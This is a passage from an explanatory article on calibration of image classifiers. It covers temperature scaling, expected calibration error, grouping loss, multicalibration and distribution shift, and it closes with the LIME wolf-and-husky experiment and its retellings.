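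Temperature scaling doesn't change the classifier's answers or accuracy, because the largest logit remains the largest. With only two labels, the ranking of photographs by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling can't improve discrimination. With more labels, the ranking can change, because each score then depends on several gaps between logits.

To choose *T*, developers keep the network's weights fixed and find the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labeled photographs held out from training. This takes a fraction of a second. Applying the chosen *T* reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and the ECEs of the two ImageNet networks to about 2%.

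A single value of *T* can't correct every pattern of errors. If the 100 answers in the worked example came from a classifier with two labels, the best *T* would be about 2. The scores of 0.95 would fall to 0.81, close to their accuracy of 0.80. But the scores of 0.65, which already matched their accuracy, would fall to 0.58. The ECE would still be about 0.04, down from 0.09.

Guo and colleagues concluded that one number could describe most of the miscalibration in their networks. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, giving each label its own scaling factor did no better than using a single *T*. An even more flexible method, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out photographs and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

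Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, chose *T* more directly, by making average confidence equal to accuracy on the held-out photographs. They tried both methods on eight combinations of network and image collection. All eight needed a *T* above 1, which means they were overconfident, and the two methods gave similar values. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual method reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0%, and theirs reduced it to 2.5%. Correcting the average level of confidence was apparently enough to remove most of the calibration error.

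### Why temperature scaling preserves the answer

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) analyze the method mathematically in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* and trace its earliest use to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. They show that raising the temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities for a given photograph more even. This holds for entropy, the standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, and for a wide range of other measures. But when the probabilities are averaged over a whole collection of photographs, a higher temperature can make the overall proportions of "wolf" and "husky" less even.

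They also describe temperature scaling geometrically. Suppose we want probabilities that have a particular entropy and stay as close as possible to the original ones. If closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the solution is always the original classifier at another temperature. Temperature scaling therefore changes the overall level of confidence and as little else as possible.

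Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the classifier's answer. A linear correction computes each new logit as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. Any more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some answers and, as a result, the accuracy.

They also identify a case in which the method backfires. If a classifier gets every held-out photograph right, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and every score approaches 1. Those scores would be correct only if the classifier never made mistakes, and it is more likely that the held-out set was too small to include any. One safeguard is to forbid values of *T* below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

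Mattei and Loureiro say nobody has fully explained why temperature scaling works so well even though the ideal correction is generally nonlinear, including in very simple cases.

### Newer image models

The 2017 results suggested that networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 models from 16 families. Several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older models. One of them was the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

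The older trend held within most families, with larger models more accurate but slightly less well calibrated. Differences between families mattered more. At the same accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, which are based on the ResNet design, and changing the size of a BiT model didn't close the gap.

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether the amount of data could explain the improvement. They compared BiT models that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smaller BiT model had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. This is evidence against the simple idea that large datasets make scores trustworthy, but it doesn't rule it out, because all the models finished training on the same ImageNet photographs, and that last stage could have set the level of confidence. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design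 matters more.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite error in three later models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, whose confidence scores on ImageNet were too low. The table compares ConvNeXt with a ViT model from the earlier generation.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

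If ConvNeXt's scores were too low at every level of confidence, they averaged about 77%. Correcting them requires a temperature below 1, which Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard would rule out. Hekler and colleagues tested only six models on ImageNet and didn't establish why the scores were too low. They suggest that possible explanations include network design, the data used for early training, and training methods such as deliberately altering the photographs.

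Their results also varied with the subject of the images. They retrained four kinds of network on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On all four collections, the convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, were better calibrated than the transformers. The convolutional networks included ConvNeXt, which had done poorly on ImageNet. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but helped less on the other three.

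The largest recent comparison, by Berta and colleagues, covers nearly 2,000 combinations of classifier and dataset. It ranks correction methods by how much they improve the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalizes a correction that makes all the scores the same. On image tasks, leaving the scores uncorrected beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods. On ImageNet, the best method blended temperature-scaled scores with the original scores and with equal scores for every label. Plain temperature scaling also did better than leaving the scores uncorrected.

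For data in tables, however, no correction method consistently improved on the original scores across one large group of tasks with two labels. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that correction often made the strongest classifiers for such data worse, perhaps partly because holding back data to fit the correction leaves less for training.

### Why ordinary training can produce calibrated scores

Some networks are well calibrated without any correction. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a network is well calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its scores alone can lower a strictly proper loss. Calibration is thus a kind of local optimum, and reaching it is much easier than learning the true frequency for every photograph.

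Networks can't carry out every conceivable adjustment, such as one that treats 0.950 and 0.951 completely differently. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth adjustments, which change similar scores by similar amounts. They measure miscalibration with a related quantity called smooth calibration error, which doesn't jump the way ECE does. For squared loss and two possible outcomes, they prove that

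(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible reduction in loss ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

If the two outcomes in the worked example are "right" and "wrong", the smooth calibration error is 0.09. By the theorem, the possible reduction in squared loss is then between 0.0081 and 0.18. The actual reduction is 0.0135, which comes from lowering 0.95 to 0.80 and leaving 0.65 unchanged. If almost no such reduction is possible after training, the classifier must be close to calibrated.

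It is less certain whether training gets that far. Besides offering their heuristic about extra layers, Błasiok and colleagues speculate that gradient descent might find such an adjustment within the existing layers. They also prove a result for an idealized procedure that minimizes squared loss plus λ times a penalty for complexity. If the procedure can apply any smooth adjustment, and doing so adds at most one unit of complexity, its smooth calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.0001, for example, the error is at most 0.01. Nobody has shown that the training of real networks matches this procedure.

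The explanation applies only when no such improvement remains on new photographs, so it doesn't cover networks whose logits were inflated by training, such as Guo and colleagues' ResNet. Temperature scaling is a smooth adjustment fitted to photographs the network hadn't memorized. Mattei and Loureiro call it an apparent paradox that minimizing the same loss a second time can fix a problem left by the first. This works because the second step fits a single number to held-out photographs, which gives it far less opportunity to overfit than fitting millions of weights to the training set.

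Underconfidence may have a similar origin. If developers train a network on deliberately altered photographs that are harder to recognize, scores that suit those photographs could be too low for ordinary ones. This explanation would fit Hekler and colleagues' results, but they didn't test it.

### Confidence and accuracy on familiar data

On ImageNet photographs, the ViT model's confidence scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points before any correction and 2.1 points afterward. Confidence is therefore related to accuracy, contrary to the strongest form of the critics' claim.

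Even the badly overconfident ResNet's scores contained information about which answers were likely to be right. After Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number, accuracy rose with confidence along almost the whole diagonal of the reliability diagram. If accuracy had been the same at every level of confidence, no temperature could have matched the widely varying scores to it. Temperature scaling adds no information about individual photographs, so the information about which answers were likely to be right must already have been in the original scores.

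You can't tell from a confidence score alone how far it is from the classifier's actual accuracy. Guo and colleagues needed 5,000 held-out photographs with true labels to find the temperature for CIFAR-100, and they assumed that later photographs would come from the same distribution.

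## What a calibrated score still leaves unknown

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence score of 0.95 to each of 1,000 photographs. It gets the 950 ordinary ones right and the 50 unusual ones wrong. Its accuracy is 95%, so it is perfectly calibrated on this collection, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. Yet anyone who uses it on one of the unusual photographs will get a wrong answer with a score of 0.95.

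A program could produce the same scores by giving its overall accuracy as the score for every answer, much as the program that always answered "wolf" gave the overall frequency of wolves, or base rate. Real classifiers do better because they give different scores to different photographs, but the same problem can arise among photographs that share a score.

### Which cases to count together

Calibration compares a score with how often answers with that score are correct, so measuring it requires a set of cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that only a score of 0 or 1 could match the accuracy of a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

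The chance that one answer is right therefore depends on which other cases we count with it. For one of the 50 unusual photographs, that chance is 95% if we count all 1,000 photographs and 0% if we count only the unusual ones, and both figures are correct. It isn't always obvious which set to use. If a classifier correctly classifies 98% of outdoor photographs and 60% of photographs taken at night, an outdoor photograph taken at night belongs to both sets. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

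*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition of calibration. A model is calibrated if there is some way to sort inputs into sets so that its prediction for each input equals the true average for that input's set. Suppose a town gets rain on half the days in the wet six months and a tenth of the days in the dry six months. A forecaster who ignores the season and always gives a 30% chance of rain is calibrated over the year. A forecaster who gives 50% in the wet months and 10% in the dry months is also calibrated, and those forecasts are more useful.

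The finest possible sorting groups two photographs together only if they match in every pixel. Ideally, a network trained with cross-entropy loss would learn the true frequency of wolf photographs in each group. But hardly any photograph occurs twice, so researchers can't measure this frequency by counting.

Researchers can compare confidence with accuracy within subgroups that are large enough. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) did this for XGBoost, a classifier for data in tables, with people grouped by ethnicity and education. In nine of the subgroups, average confidence stayed between 56.0% and 58.2%, while accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 54.8%. The excess of confidence over accuracy was smallest for people of Asian or other ethnicity with some college education, at 1.7 percentage points, and largest for Hispanic college graduates, at 11.6 points. Lowering everyone's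 score by the average excess would leave scores too high for some subgroups and make them too low for others.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true frequencies vary among cases with the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known decomposition of prediction error to define it. For squared error, it is

average (*S* − *Y*)² = average (*S* − *C*)² + average (*C* − *Q*)² + average *Q*(1 − *Q*)

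*S* is the confidence score, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Q* is the true chance of a right answer for a given photograph, and *C* is the average of *Q* over all photographs with the same score. The three terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss comes from photographs that don't contain enough information to determine the label, so no classifier can avoid it.

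The table applies the formula to three cases. The third expands an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, in which a classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Half of them have a true risk of 100% and the other half 20%.

| Case | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.95; 950 answers certain to be right, 50 certain to be wrong | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
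| Score 0.95; every answer has a 95% chance of being right | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Score 0.6; half the people at 100% risk, half at 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The first two cases have the same accuracy, ECE, squared error and reliability diagram. But a better classifier could avoid every mistake in the first case, while no classifier could do better in the second.

High accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.7 for two equally common kinds of photograph. Wolves appear in 55% of the first kind and 85% of the second, which average to 70%, so the score is calibrated. "Wolf" is the best answer for both kinds, so accuracy is as high as it can be, but the score differs from the true rate for each kind by 0.15.

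Since *Q* is unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide images with similar scores by their features in the network's second-to-last layer, using a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules. They fit the tree on half of the images and measure accuracy in each region on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate the estimate. If images with a score of 0.7 split into equal regions with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. The method doesn't detect variation inside a region. They also correct for small samples and for differences in score within a bin, both of which would make the estimate too high.

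They applied this to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One of them, a small ConvNeXt, remained strongly overconfident in one region of its features and underconfident in another, even after a correction had calibrated its scores overall. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was. The networks also showed grouping loss on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially degraded photographs, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

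The method found few hidden subgroups like the 50 unusual photographs among ordinary photographs, which supports reading the score as a probability there. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the true grouping loss can be larger than a lower bound near zero. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had detectable grouping loss only on topics absent from its training. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also found substantial grouping loss in language models.

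Recalibration can't remove grouping loss. Any correction based on the score alone, such as temperature scaling with two labels, turns every 0.95 into the same new number, so the ordinary and unusual photographs still share a score. Separating them requires other information about the photographs.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration uses such information by requiring calibration within many subgroups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect people from unfair predictions, such as when a lender gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but they hurt members who would repay.

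A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, on every subgroup in a chosen collection. For example, among the members of a subgroup who receive a prediction of 0.8, the average true frequency must be within α of 0.8, with an allowance for sets too small to check. The subgroups may overlap, so one person can belong to several.

To achieve this, the method repeatedly finds members of a subgroup whose shared prediction differs from their observed frequency by more than α, and shifts their predictions toward that frequency. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops. In the example of 1,000 photographs, if "unusual" is one of the subgroups, the method lowers the predicted chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0 for the unusual photographs and raises it to 1 for the others. The grouping loss falls from 0.0475 to zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues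 prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

The guarantee has several requirements:

- Someone must choose the collection of subgroups, and a program must be able to determine membership from the input.
- Each subgroup must make up at least a fraction γ of the population.
- Developers need labeled examples from the population in which they will use the predictor. In the simplest version of the proof, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups and with the sixth power of 1/γ. Going from a thousand subgroups to a million doubles it, whereas halving the smallest permitted subgroup multiplies it by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a better bound.
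- The computing time of their general method grows in proportion to the number of subgroups.

Developers cannot guarantee calibration for every possible subgroup, because that would essentially require perfect predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was far too high for the subgroup made up of the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. Multicalibration therefore covers only subgroups that a program can identify from the available data. To cover animals photographed against unusual backgrounds, developers would have to include them as one of the subgroups and obtain enough labeled examples.

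### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Checking calibration in many subgroups means estimating it from small samples, and each estimate can be wrong in either direction. Wide bins make ECE too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel, while small samples make it too high. Minderer and colleagues show that the upward error also depends on the classifier's accuracy. In a bin of *n* images with the same score, chance adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the expected squared gap between score and accuracy, where *p* is the true accuracy. With 100 images, this is 0.0025 at 50% accuracy, equivalent to a gap of 5 percentage points, and 0.000475 at 95% accuracy, or about 2.2 points.

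A less accurate classifier can therefore look worse calibrated just because its results are noisier. More bins increase the effect because each contains fewer images. When Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models of different accuracy, the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECESweep to choose the number of bins. It keeps adding bins as long as each bin is at least as accurate as the less confident one before it. This makes the number of bins less arbitrary but assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy. In the earlier example, where answers scored 0.99 were less accurate than those scored 0.91, ECESweep would put them all in one bin and miss the errors.

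According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the calibration error of exact scores without further assumptions, however large the sample. Few answers share exactly the same score, and accuracy at one score need not resemble accuracy at a neighboring score. Calibration error is easier to estimate when scores are grouped into bins. The estimate tends to be too high, but the excess shrinks as the sample grows, provided that the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. It still describes only the bins, not the exact scores.

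ECE covers only the winning label, and it usually pools the answers for all labels. If all 100 "wolf" answers with a score of 0.9 are right, and 80 of 100 "husky" answers with the same score are right, the ECE is zero, even though the "husky" answers are less than 90% reliable. Testing each label separately would show this, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues had too few images per label to do so. Studies therefore often also report the Brier score or cross-entropy loss, neither of which needs bins.

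### Calibration under distribution shift

Grouping loss can turn into calibration error when the mix of cases changes. If the share of unusual photographs rises from 5% to 50%, the classifier in the opening example still gives every photograph a score of 0.95, but its accuracy falls to 50% and its ECE rises from zero to 45%. If the classifier had a 95% chance of being right on every photograph, changing the mix would make no difference.

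Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided the standard early measurements in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 degraded versions of the test photographs, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. They compared uncorrected networks, networks with temperature scaling fitted to undistorted photographs, and ensembles, which average the predictions of ten separately trained networks. In the table, the median is the ECE on a typical distorted version, and a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

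| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped on these images, but much less as the distortions grew stronger. In another test, of predicting clicks on online ads, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles were generally the most robust, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

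Two years later, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE on ImageNet-C rose less for two newer designs without convolutions, ViT and MLP-Mixer, than for other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but tended to lose less calibration under distortion. The families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also well calibrated on several collections of naturally different images. They therefore thought it reasonable to hope that good calibration on familiar data would generally carry over to unfamiliar data.

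In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, whose confidence scores were too low on ImageNet, became better calibrated on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure. Their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The ECE of the three models fell because their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which partly canceled the original underconfidence. The lower ECE doesn't mean that their scores became more useful for identifying errors.

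Correcting the underconfidence removed this accidental protection. At the two strongest levels of distortion, EVA's ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. When Hekler and colleagues retrained models on skin photographs and distorted the images, ECE rose with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast amounts of similar data, not from the designs.

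In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different stains on tissue slides. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, the best correction added unrelated photographs of textures to the familiar images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten familiar images worked well. Adding the textures lowered calibration error under shift but often raised it on familiar data.

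*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for satellite images. It tested 16 networks, some first trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. On two collections where every network received the same color images, the average ECE on clear images was 2.3% for the networks first trained on satellite or aerial images and 2.4% for the others. Under heavy simulated cloud, the first group's average rose to 44% and the second's to 25%, a difference that calibration on clear images did not predict.

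At the highest cloud level, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the scores stayed so high that a rule to set aside low-confidence answers would have set aside almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the decline. A more complex method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Language models have similar trouble, though *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a model trained to state its confidence on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on two other sets of questions.

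### Why recalibrating on familiar data can't guarantee calibration elsewhere

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's scores to match its accuracy on familiar data. The adjustment remains right only if scores relate to accuracy in the same way on new cases, which familiar data can't establish. Developers often have plenty of new photographs, but without labels, these don't establish it either.

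Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that, without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee calibration on new data using only labeled familiar data and unlabeled new data. For any such procedure, there is a situation in which its average calibration error is at least 25 percentage points.

Suppose, for example, that two places have identical photographs, and a classifier gives identical answers and scores in both. In one place, three quarters of the answers are right, whatever the photograph shows, and in the other only a quarter are. Without labels from either place, a procedure for correcting the scores receives the same input in both and must produce the same corrected scores. If it gives every answer 0.5, it is off by 0.25 in both places, and any other choice is off by at least that much in one of them.

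One common assumption that would help is covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't. Suppose photographs taken at dusk make up 2% of the familiar data and 20% of the new data. Developers can give each familiar dusk photograph ten times its usual weight when fitting the correction. Afrin and Shihab show that with exact weights, the average loss on familiar data equals the average loss on new data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes another correction for covariate shift that lowered calibration error on simulated data. Weighting fails if the familiar data contain no dusk photographs. Developers also can't tell from unlabeled photographs whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

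A correction fitted to a few labels from the new setting can work better than one fitted to the old setting. Afrin and Shihab tested corrections on 13 language models that grade other models' answers, moving from one kind of task to another. Platt scaling, which rescales the logit and adds a constant, had a harm rate of 34% when fitted on the old task. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 9%. The two methods also work differently, and each test used only 24 answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new labels.

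## The wolf and husky experiment

Calibration measurements can show that a classifier does badly on unusual photographs, but not which features led to its wrong answers. The best-known attempt to find such a feature involved a classifier that labeled a husky "wolf" because the dog was on snow. The snow was a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data without making the label true. The researchers gave the classifier this flaw on purpose, to test whether other people would notice it. The story is sometimes told as if they had built a good classifier and then discovered the flaw.

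### A classifier built to fail

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input a classifier's answer depends on. To test whether such explanations help people recognize a classifier that has learned the wrong thing, they trained such a classifier.

The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained, and recorded the features from its first max-pooling layer. Features that early in the network mostly capture local colors and edges, not whole animals. The researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier on those features. A classifier that only detected snow could label all 20 photographs correctly.

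On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why or why not, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background.

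| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large for such a small group, but there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The study also didn't test a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have made people distrust one too. The ten photographs already included the two mistakes that hinted at the problem. Someone shown only wolves on snow and huskies on grass would have seen the classifier get every photograph right.

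### How LIME explains an answer

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It doesn't look at a classifier's weights. It only needs to run the classifier on altered copies of the input, so it works with any kind of classifier. For a photograph, it takes these steps:

1. Split the photograph into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
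3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its score for the label of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original photograph.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.
6. Show the patches that raise the score most, and hide the rest.

The linear model *g* is the one that minimizes

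Σ exp(−*D*²/σ²) · (*f* − *g*)²

where the sum runs over the copies, *f* is the classifier's score for a copy, *g* is the linear model's prediction of that score, *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a photograph of a husky has just two patches, the animal and the snow, and a classifier gives these scores:

| Visible patches | Score for "wolf" |
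|---|---|
| Animal and snow | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.85 |
| Animal only | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The linear model 0.10 + 0.75 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four scores exactly. "Snow" and "animal" are each 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME would therefore highlight the snow. A real photograph has dozens of patches, so LIME needs thousands of copies and the fit is only approximate. Explaining one answer from the full Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes.

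LIME shows what a score depends on, but not whether the answer is right. If the animal in the example were a wolf, the four scores and the explanation could be identical. A person has to know that snow in the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. In the critics' terms, LIME shows which parts of the input fit the patterns the classifier has learned.

The same method works on text, with words in place of patches. *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, describes a message that a classifier scored 0.57 for "atheism". The words "Host" and "NNTP", from the message's header, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both lowered the score to about 0.31, as the linear model predicted.

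Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. The researchers acknowledged that LIME can't explain everything. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a brownish tint, no single patch is responsible. And if the score changes in a complicated way even among near copies of the input, no linear model will describe it well.

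### What the retellings change

The University of California, Irvine (UCI) published an account of a talk by Singh, who taught there. In this version, one of Singh's students built a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours. It "seemed to work" at first, but LIME then showed that it was only detecting snow. The account doesn't mention that anyone had chosen the training photographs to produce this result.

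A set of slides by Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), also titled *Why Should I Trust You?*, may explain the misunderstanding. The slides show the classifier's answers with the words "Only 1 mistake!" and later include the line "We've built a great snow detector". Their text leaves out the fact that the photographs were hand-picked, so an audience could easily take the classifier for an honest attempt. The slides also count one mistake, while participants in the published study saw two.

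The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to detect snow instead of wolves when snow separates the wolves from the huskies in its 20 training photographs as well as the animals' appearance does. It does not show whether, or how often, this happens with normal training data.

Some researchers also misdescribe the classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that LIME showed "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background". This suggests that the flaw was in a large network trained on a huge collection of photographs. The logistic regression learned to associate snow with wolves, and Inception only supplied it with features from an early layer.

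The paper's text doesn't report a confidence score for the husky that the classifier called a wolf. Logistic regression computes a score, but either 0.55 or 0.99 would have produced the answer "wolf". There is some reason to suspect that the score was high. With so many features and only 20 photographs, some choice of weights almost certainly classified them all correctly, and Soudry and colleagues proved that training then keeps raising the scores. But a penalty on large weights would have limited this, and the paper doesn't describe the settings. The experiment therefore supports premise 4 of the argument, that a background can predict the label without making it true, but by itself it doesn't support premise 5, that the score can stay high when the answer is wrong.

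Some researchers make the opposite mistake and treat a high score as evidence that a classifier uses the right features. *DCENWCNet* (2025) reports scores of about 0.85 to 1.00 for a white blood cell classifier and presents them as a sign that the classifier relies on clinically meaningful features "rather than spurious artifacts". But spurious features can raise a score too. In the two-patch example, the snow contributed 0.75 of the 0.90 score. The paper's LIME pictures, which mostly highlight the cells, are better evidence than the scores.

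### Repeating the experiment

Van Busschbach (2023) repeated the experiment in a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*. The 20 training photographs again showed wolves on snow and huskies without it, but the logistic regression used raw pixel colors instead of Inception's features. It got only seven of ten test photographs right, even though these had the same bias as the training set. The main result held up, since LIME highlighted snow both for a wolf and for a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf.

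The thesis also found several weaknesses in LIME:

- For a husky without snow, LIME highlighted nothing. The classifier answered "husky" because snow was absent, and greying out patches never adds snow, so it gave the same answer for every copy. The thesis recorded the classifier's answers and not its scores, which probably made this worse, since scores can change when the answer doesn't.
- Running LIME again with different random copies highlighted slightly different patches.
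- Covering the patches in black instead of grey also changed which ones LIME highlighted.

The snow was easy to recognize despite these changes, but a subtler bias might not have been. Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to deal with such problems. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, the field has no agreed standard for evaluating them, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

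In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version of the human study with 242 people recruited online. They used a similar set of biased photographs and a version of Inception. They asked people to predict the classifier's answers, which is a stricter test of understanding than asking whether they trusted it. Half the answers shown were wrong, so people who only named the animal would do no better than chance.

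In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without explanations. While studying, some groups also saw explanations in the form of heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affect the classifier's answer. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph and were unrelated to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two control groups and the three explanation methods that helped significantly.

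| Explanation while studying | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME, but they did test Occlusion, a similar method that covers parts of the photograph and records how the score changes. The control maps show that the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. Their study provides stronger evidence than the original one that explanations can help people discover a background bias.

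But none of the six methods helped people predict a network's answers on a harder problem. The network, trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image affects a classifier's answer, but not which features of that part matter. People can easily tell snow from grass when a map highlights the ground, but a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, shape or color matters.

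### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers call a learned reliance on a spurious feature a shortcut. The wolf classifier's makers knew about its shortcut in advance. LIME is more useful when it reveals a shortcut that nobody knew about, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe one case where it did.

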